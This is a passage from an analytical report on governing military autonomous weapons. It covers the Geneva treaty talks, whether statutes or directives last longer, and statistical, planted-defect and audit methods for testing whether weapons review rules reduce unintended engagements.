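Whoever was right, a contract is a weak safeguard because it limits only one supplier's product. Suppose five companies make suitable models, and each is 80 per cent likely to refuse to let the military use its model in autonomous weapons. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the department has a 67 per cent chance of finding a willing supplier. The memorandum further improves the department's odds by directing agencies to buy from several suppliers rather than depend on one.

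Contract limits can also fail to cover the uses that matter most. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate attacks on Iran, but if officers approved each target, those attacks would not have breached a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva talks

A treaty could bind several countries. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

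At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states considered whether to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers the technology.

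Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the week. He favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is specific:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
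| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding, and either the United States or Russia can still block a binding version.

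The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, because consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty. JURIST reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of one.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that only binding rules can close a gap in existing law. His main example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and forensic analysis indicated that it flew without a link to its operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. International criminal law generally requires intent, and the operators had chosen a type of target rather than those victims. He wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and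 liability for the companies that build them.

Others reply that commanders are already responsible for the weapons they launch. His example shows why intent would be hard to prove. But a treaty would probably not have bound the forces that launched this drone, because Russia opposed even negotiating one.

States that want a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Countries did this with landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States and Russia did not.

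### Do binding rules last longer?

The Pentagon's recent history suggests that statutes protect safety rules. Hegseth was able to shrink the independent testing office in 2025, but only Congress can abolish it. Writing the senior review into law would also prevent his Barrier Removal Board from overriding it. But if Congress also copied the directive's waiver, the deputy secretary could still set the review aside for urgent military need.

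Leaders can also work around a statute. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs approval from Congress, and Vincent quotes an internal memo of 30 November on what to do without it. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Leaders would search a law on autonomous weapons for unused powers and loose definitions in the same way.

Supporters of internal policy usually argue that it can keep up with technology. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on military AI may be out of date within six months. CSIS wants the rules to cover targeting software, and a defense secretary could in principle make that change with one signature.

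In practice the department took more than ten years to revise the directive, and it has now missed the president's 90-day deadline. Congress passes a defence act every year. It first required reports on senior reviews in the act for fiscal 2025, then tightened the rules on waivers in the following year's act. So a statute need not be slower to change than a directive, although Congress can leave a bad rule in place for decades because nobody has the votes to change it.

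The department's expertise is a better reason to leave some matters to it. A law that required 299 test flights without a failure might suit a cheap drone but would be impractical for a multimillion-dollar missile. Congress could instead require independent tests, written approval and records of failures, and let specialists set the numbers. Horowitz takes a similar position. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

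Nuclear treaties offer the longest record of binding rules between rivals. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) credit these treaties with limiting missile defences and eliminating whole classes of weapons. But the United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each after about 30 years. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

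Leaders also abandon binding rules when they feel threatened enough, but usually more slowly and in public. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving either nuclear treaty, which gave allies and opponents time to object, whereas a defense secretary can replace the directive overnight.

Inspectors could also check compliance with the nuclear treaties by physical measurement, which wouldn't work for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can show whether a drone will wait for an operator's approval, and someone could change its settings after the inspectors leave. Researchers are developing methods to work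 out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without agreeing to limits. For example, two navies could tell each other how their patrol boats react to a targeting radar. That might prevent a battle neither government wanted, but either navy could change its software the next day without telling the other.

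## How could one find out whether the rules make weapons safer?

To measure a rule's effect, an evaluator has to estimate how many unintended engagements would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that number, because an army can't fight the same war both with and without the rule. Any estimate therefore depends on a comparison with other weapons, with an earlier period, or with a test in which evaluators control what reviewers see.

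### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose a new rule on target recognition halves the share of attacks that go wrong. Over the same years the army makes five times as many attacks, and it starts sending a second drone to film each strike, so it notices more of its mistakes. The figures are invented:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that go wrong | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
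| Wrong attacks | 10 | 25 |
| Share of these that the army notices | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong attacks on record | 2 | 15 |

The number on record rises more than sevenfold, although each attack is half as likely to go wrong. Conversely, an army that stops investigating its strikes will soon have a cleaner record even though its weapons are the same. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the department's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Staff who investigate whom a strike killed could supply some of the missing data on outcomes.

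Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use removes the effect of growth in use. The military already does this for aircraft. PBS reports that the Apache helicopter's rate of the most serious accidents was about 4.5 times as high in the 2024 budget year as four years earlier. For a drone that searches for targets, an evaluator would need the number of attacks, the hours of searching or the number of civilian vehicles it passed, but armed forces rarely publish any of these.

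An evaluator also has to keep the same definition of what counts throughout. The Gettysburg's second missile, which narrowly missed a friendly jet, counts under the directive's 2023 wording but not under the 2012 wording, which covered only force that did damage. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would return to counting only force that does damage. An evaluator who used each version's own definition could mistake a change in wording for a change in safety.

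Weapons that never reach the field cause no incidents. If a senior review stopped a drone that would have killed 50 people by mistake, no list of incidents would include those 50 deaths. Such a list would also omit soldiers who died because a good weapon was delayed in review.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

An evaluator might want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real halving of the incident rate, using a test that wrongly reports a difference only 5 per cent of the time when the rule does nothing. If incidents happen independently, the count in any period varies by chance around its expected value. The square root of such a count has a variance of about one quarter, however large the count is, which leads to a simple formula. Let *r* be the incident rate after the rule divided by the rate before it. With equal use in both periods, the expected number of incidents in the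 earlier period must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84)² / [2(1 − √r)²]

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent standard and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection.

| True effect of the rule | Incidents needed before | Incidents expected after |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the rate by a quarter | 219 | 164 |
| Halves it | 46 | 23 |
| Cuts it by three quarters | 16 | 4 |

The published inquiries into highly automated weapons yield only five cases between 1988 and 2024, too few to show statistically that a rule reduced incidents. Even if all five had happened before a rule and none in an equally busy period afterwards, the result would miss the 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. If the rule had done nothing, all five would still fall on the same side of the date one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time.

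People often read too much into small numbers like these. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that the Navy and Marine Corps had 14 flying accidents of the most serious class in fiscal 2025, up from eight the year before. If they flew the same amount in both years and the risk didn't change, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 29 per cent of the time.

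An army that made ten wrong attacks a year would need 4.6 years of records from before the rule and another 4.6 years from after it. If it noticed only one in five of its wrong attacks, it would need 23 years of records from each period, and it would have replaced the drones several times by then.

### Near misses and failed tests

A near miss is an event that could have ended in a wrong attack but didn't. If a drone has 20 recorded near misses for every wrong attack, its users will have recorded 46 near misses by the time it has made two or three wrong attacks. Evaluators could use these near misses to judge a rule within months.

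But near misses can rise because a safeguard works. If engineers teach the drone to break off whenever its camera picture looks unfamiliar, it will abandon more attacks and make fewer wrong ones. Evaluators should therefore record whether luck or a safeguard prevented the harm. A fall in lucky escapes, such as a missile missing a friendly jet by one or two lengths, is good news. But it may also be good news if drones more often turn away from targets such as water tankers because their software is unsure.

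Failed tests are the easiest data to collect. Evaluators could run the same trials on weapons designed before and after a rule took effect, and a simulator could produce 46 errors overnight. The comparison is fair because both groups face the same conditions, but it covers only the conditions on the range or in the simulator.

Aviation has the longest experience of collecting near misses. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had discussed how low their clearance allowed them to descend. Less than two months earlier, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that United shared the lesson only inside the company. According to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, United also told the Federal Aviation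 Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, which replied that it didn't know what to do with the information.

The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union explained that pilots would not confess to an agency that could punish them. So in April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting reports, through what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

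A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA hasn't found another violation by the same pilot in the past five years. The protection does not extend to accidents, crimes, or conduct that shows a lack of competence. Two analysts read each report within five working days. Staff then remove the names and eventually destroy the original. By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts to organisations that could fix the problem. One set of reports concerned blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, a hazard the FAA had missed when it approved the plant.

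Voluntary reports are good for finding hazards but cannot show how often they occur. Pilots and others filed about 400 reports a month with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, although flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that nobody has verified the reports, and FAA's *Business Rules* says that under 20 per cent of them enter the database.

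NASA also surveyed a sample of pilots about how often they had met particular hazards, which in principle can give rates. The National Academies found that respondents often seemed to round their answers to convenient numbers, and it had serious concerns about the accuracy of the data. A weapon's automatic log would be a better source for rates, and voluntary reports could explain why events happened.

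An army could run a version of the aviation system for drone crews. A crew that launched into the wrong area and recalled the drone in time could report the mistake without fear of a reprimand. Attacks on the wrong target would need a separate, compulsory channel, because an army can't promise to keep civilian deaths confidential. To protect military secrets, the system could run inside a single service on a classified network. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes similar "closed" programmes in aviation, which individual airlines run for their own staff under an agreement with the FAA and the pilots' union.

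Closed systems carry a risk that lessons stay inside one organisation, as they may have done at United. Several US military services fly the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. GAO found that those running the programme had not proactively shared hazard and accident reports with Osprey units in the other services. Known hazards can also go unresolved. In a related review, GAO counted 28 unresolved serious and medium risks in the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. The incident repository proposed in the Senate would have to avoid both failures, and its records would need common fields for weapon, software version, conditions and outcome. The Pentagon's instruction on accident records, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, also links standard data to accurate trends.

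### Comparing weapons in service

With enough data, an evaluator could compare weapons that went through senior review with weapons that were exempt or had a waiver. Congress now requires dated lists of approvals and waivers, and an evaluator with a security clearance could match them against incident records.

A comparison of reviewed and exempt weapons is badly biased against the review, because the review covers the weapons most likely to go wrong. Suppose that unsupervised drones attack the wrong target 2 per cent of the time without a review and 1 per cent with one, while exempt ship guns do so 0.2 per cent of the time. The review halves the drones' errors, but the reviewed drones still attack the wrong target five times as often as the exempt guns.

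Weapons whose review was waived would make a closer comparison, since they would otherwise have needed review. But a waiver requires urgent military need, so these weapons would probably reach troops in a hurry and during heavy fighting. They might do worse than reviewed weapons even if the review did nothing to improve safety.

Comparing periods before and after a rule change avoids the differences between kinds of weapon, but enemies, software and the pace of war change too. Governments also tend to write rules after a disaster, as the US Navy did with SUBSAFE, and an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, with or without a new rule.

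Comparison with a group that the change didn't affect can help separate the rule's effect from other causes. The July 2025 drone memorandum allows this comparison because it removed some safety checks for drones of up to 55 pounds but not for heavier ones. Suppose wrong attacks rose from four to nine per thousand among the lighter drones, and from four to six among the heavier ones. The rise among the heavier drones suggests that two of the lighter drones' five extra wrong attacks per thousand would have happened anyway, and the lost checks might explain the other three.

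That estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This assumption is more plausible if the comparison includes only drones just above and just below 55 pounds, but few models may be that close to the line, and manufacturers have a reason to build drones that weigh 54 pounds. The comparison would also test only the airworthiness and release checks, not the senior review.

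An army introducing a new rule could design a better comparison. If 12 brigades have to adopt the rule and the trainers can prepare only three each quarter, the army could draw lots for the order. It could then compare the brigades that have adopted the rule with those still waiting, and a commander's enthusiasm would not affect which brigades went first. The comparison could still be skewed if the army had to send the first three brigades to the hardest sector. The design works better for rules about use, such as a check on recent reconnaissance before launch, than for a review that approves each weapon once for the whole army.

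### Following a single review

Evaluators can learn something from individual cases in which a review changed or stopped a design. The evidence would be a dated design, a reviewer's objection and a later design that addresses it. If the engineers kept both versions, testers can run and compare them.

For example, reviewers of the launcher-hunting drone might object that its software mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a launcher, and the engineers might then reduce the error rate to one in 200. If the drones pass 10,000 lorries in a year, the change prevents 150 wrong attacks. But if there was an 80 per cent chance that operational testers would have found the same fault later, we should attribute only 30 of the 150 prevented attacks to the review.

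This method can show that a review has worked at least once, which no public record has yet done for the directive. It is much weaker for judging how often reviews work, because officials remember the faults they caught and have reason to mention them, while the faults they missed may never become known. An evaluator should therefore draw cases at random from all reviews, including those that changed nothing, and also look for safe weapons that reviewers delayed or rejected.

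### Planting defects in the files

Evaluators can test how well reviewers spot dangerous weapons without waiting for accidents. They can write files for imaginary weapons, hide a serious defect in each, and count how many defects the review board finds. Medical journals have tested their reviewers in much the same way, by sending them papers with deliberate errors.

Each defect should be one that a careful reader could find from the file:

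| Planted defect | Clue in the file |
|---|---|
| Testers used only launchers parked in the open | The plan for using the weapon mentions enemy crews who hide under trees |
| An update made errors on water tankers 20 times as common | Overall accuracy improves, but an annex gives results by vehicle |
| Developers trained the software on the testers' withheld pictures | The same picture numbers appear in both lists |
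| Engineers checked the simulator against too few real flights | A report based on 30,000 simulated runs cites 20 live ones |
| The drone attacks by itself when its radio link fails | The cover sheet calls it semi-autonomous, but the software description doesn't |

If a board catches 14 of 20 planted defects, its estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 46 to 88 per cent. The interval is wide, but even this estimate would be far more than anyone outside the Pentagon knows now. If the true rate is near the bottom of the interval, the board misses about half of the dangerous files. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take around 80 files.

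The board must also see files without defects, because a board that rejected every file would catch all 20 defects. If the board rejected five of 20 files without defects, an army relying on it would lose a quarter of its good weapons, or at least wait longer for them.

Evaluators could give the same files to two boards that don't talk to each other and compare their decisions. The percentage of files on which they agree is a poor measure, because two boards that each approve 90 per cent of files would agree on 82 per cent by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these boards agreed on 85 per cent of files, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a weapon's approval would depend largely on which board read its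 file.

The benefit of a second board also depends on whether it overlooks the same defects as the first. Two boards that each catch 70 per cent of defects would together catch 91 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but the second board would add nothing if both missed the same six files out of 20.

Two boards can also help estimate how many faults a real file contains when nobody knows the true number. If one board finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the second board has found half of the first board's faults. That suggests it finds about half of all faults, so the file contains about 20, of which the boards have found 16 between them. The estimate is too low if both boards notice the same easy faults.

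A planted-defect test can also measure, without endangering anyone, whether the directive's own checklist helps boards find defects. Evaluators would assign some boards at random to use the checklist and have the others review the same files under the ordinary acquisition rules. They would need about 93 readings of defective files in each group, or somewhat more if each board reads many files, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 70 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

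Boards that know about a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so evaluators could mix the test files into the normal workload and have someone ready to withdraw any that pass. This would work for the lawyers and safety boards in the services, who handle many weapons. It would be hard with the three officials who conduct senior reviews, because they seem to see so few files that a false one would stand out. A good score also wouldn't prove that a board would refuse a real weapon when a general is waiting for it. Evaluators can plant only faults they already understand, so the score is likely to overstate how well the board catches faults.

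### An audit from the requirement to the unit

Besides testing the reviewers' judgement with planted defects, one could audit whether the weapon in the field is the one they approved. The US Government Accountability Office published a framework for auditing government AI in 2021, after consulting experts from government, industry and non-profit groups. It groups 31 practices under four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring), and for each practice it lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. The framework remains in use, and *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025) recommended it to the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

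An audit of autonomous weapons based on it could proceed as follows:

1. Auditors draw a random sample of weapons from purchase and stock records as well as the department's own list, so that it includes exempt, waived and supposedly semi-autonomous weapons.
2. For each weapon they trace every safety requirement to a test. GAO's framework calls for following requirements from the mission down to the component that meets them. If the drone must break off outside its search area, there should be a result showing that it does.
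3. They check which software version each test used. They then take a few drones from a depot, compute a digital fingerprint of the installed software and compare it with the tested version. GAO tells auditors to collect change logs and version records.
4. They rerun some of the tests. The framework has auditors run test cases through a model to see whether they get the reported results.
5. They inspect a random sample of logs from real missions, including ones in which the drone attacked nothing, and compare time, place and target with the limits in the approval.
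6. They visit units without much warning and ask commanders what the drone may attack, where, and for how long.

For the launcher-hunting drone, an audit might find that 36 of 40 requirements have a test, but that testers ran only 12 of those tests on the version now in service. If four of ten commanders have never heard that the lawyer approved attacks on only two models of launcher, then even a well-reasoned legal review has failed at the last step, which is informing the commanders.

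Step 5 depends on logs that may be lost in the attack. Senator Schiff's bill would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions detailed enough for a later review. Until weapons keep such records where they would survive an attack, auditors would have to report how many logs were missing, because the flights without logs may be the ones that went wrong.

GAO wrote its framework for all kinds of agencies, and one of its examples would mislead an auditor of weapons. It suggests that object-recognition software may need less frequent monitoring than software for detecting fraudulent emails, because the appearance of an object rarely changes quickly, while fraudsters keep adjusting their methods. Target-recognition software needs frequent monitoring too, because an enemy can change a launcher's appearance in a minute by throwing a tarpaulin over it.

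An audit of this kind would produce better evidence than GAO's October 2026 audit, which relied heavily on what officials said about their own projects. It would be closer to the Navy's SUBSAFE audits. But it would measure coverage and compliance, not whether the rules make weapons safer.

### Access to secrets, and freedom from the people being audited

Secrecy makes these methods harder but not impossible, because evaluators can hold security clearances. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) reminds officials that the Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to whatever staff and materials the office considers necessary. The office is checking what became of recommendations from five earlier reports, two of them classified. In the same month, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation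 of a secret programme whose objective is classified. Cleared auditors can evidently examine such programmes, but the public may not even learn what question they asked.

Auditors could publish how many weapons they sampled, how many lacked an approval, how many ran untested software, and how many planted defects the boards caught, all without naming a weapon. If a category had only two or three weapons, a total might identify one of them, so auditors would have to combine categories. A second team with security clearances could repeat part of the audit, which would give outsiders some reason to trust figures they can't check.

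The auditors also need to be independent of whoever wants the weapon and whoever wrote the rule. The inspector general works inside the department, and the president can remove whoever holds the post, as President Trump did in January 2025. GAO works for Congress and is harder for the department to influence, but it can only recommend. In its October report, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. The example of aviation also supports having one office run the confidential reports and another conduct the audits, because whoever collects near misses should not be able to punish the crews who report them.

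### Results that would count for and against the rules

Evaluators should write down in advance which results would change their minds, because almost any single figure can be explained away afterwards. For instance, a rise in reported near misses could be taken as a sign that the weapons have become more dangerous or that people are reporting more honestly.

| Method | Would count for the rules | Would count against them |
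|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | Boards using the checklist catch clearly more defects than boards without it, and still pass most sound files | Both groups catch the same share in a test large enough to show a difference |
| Two independent boards | High agreement beyond chance, and few defects that both miss | Approval depends on which board reads the file |
| Case tracing | Randomly chosen reviews include dangerous designs that changed because of an objection | Reviews change the paperwork but not the weapons |
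| Audit | Weapons in service run tested software, and units know the limits on use | Untested versions are common, or approvals are missing |
| Near misses and logs | Fewer escapes by luck for each hour of use, and known hazards get fixed | The same hazard keeps coming back after an alert |
| Incident rates | A larger fall where the rule applies than in a similar group where it doesn't | No difference, despite good compliance and enough incidents to detect a halving |
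| Cost of delay | Reviews seldom hold back weapons that later prove safe | Delays cost more lives than the faults the reviews catch |
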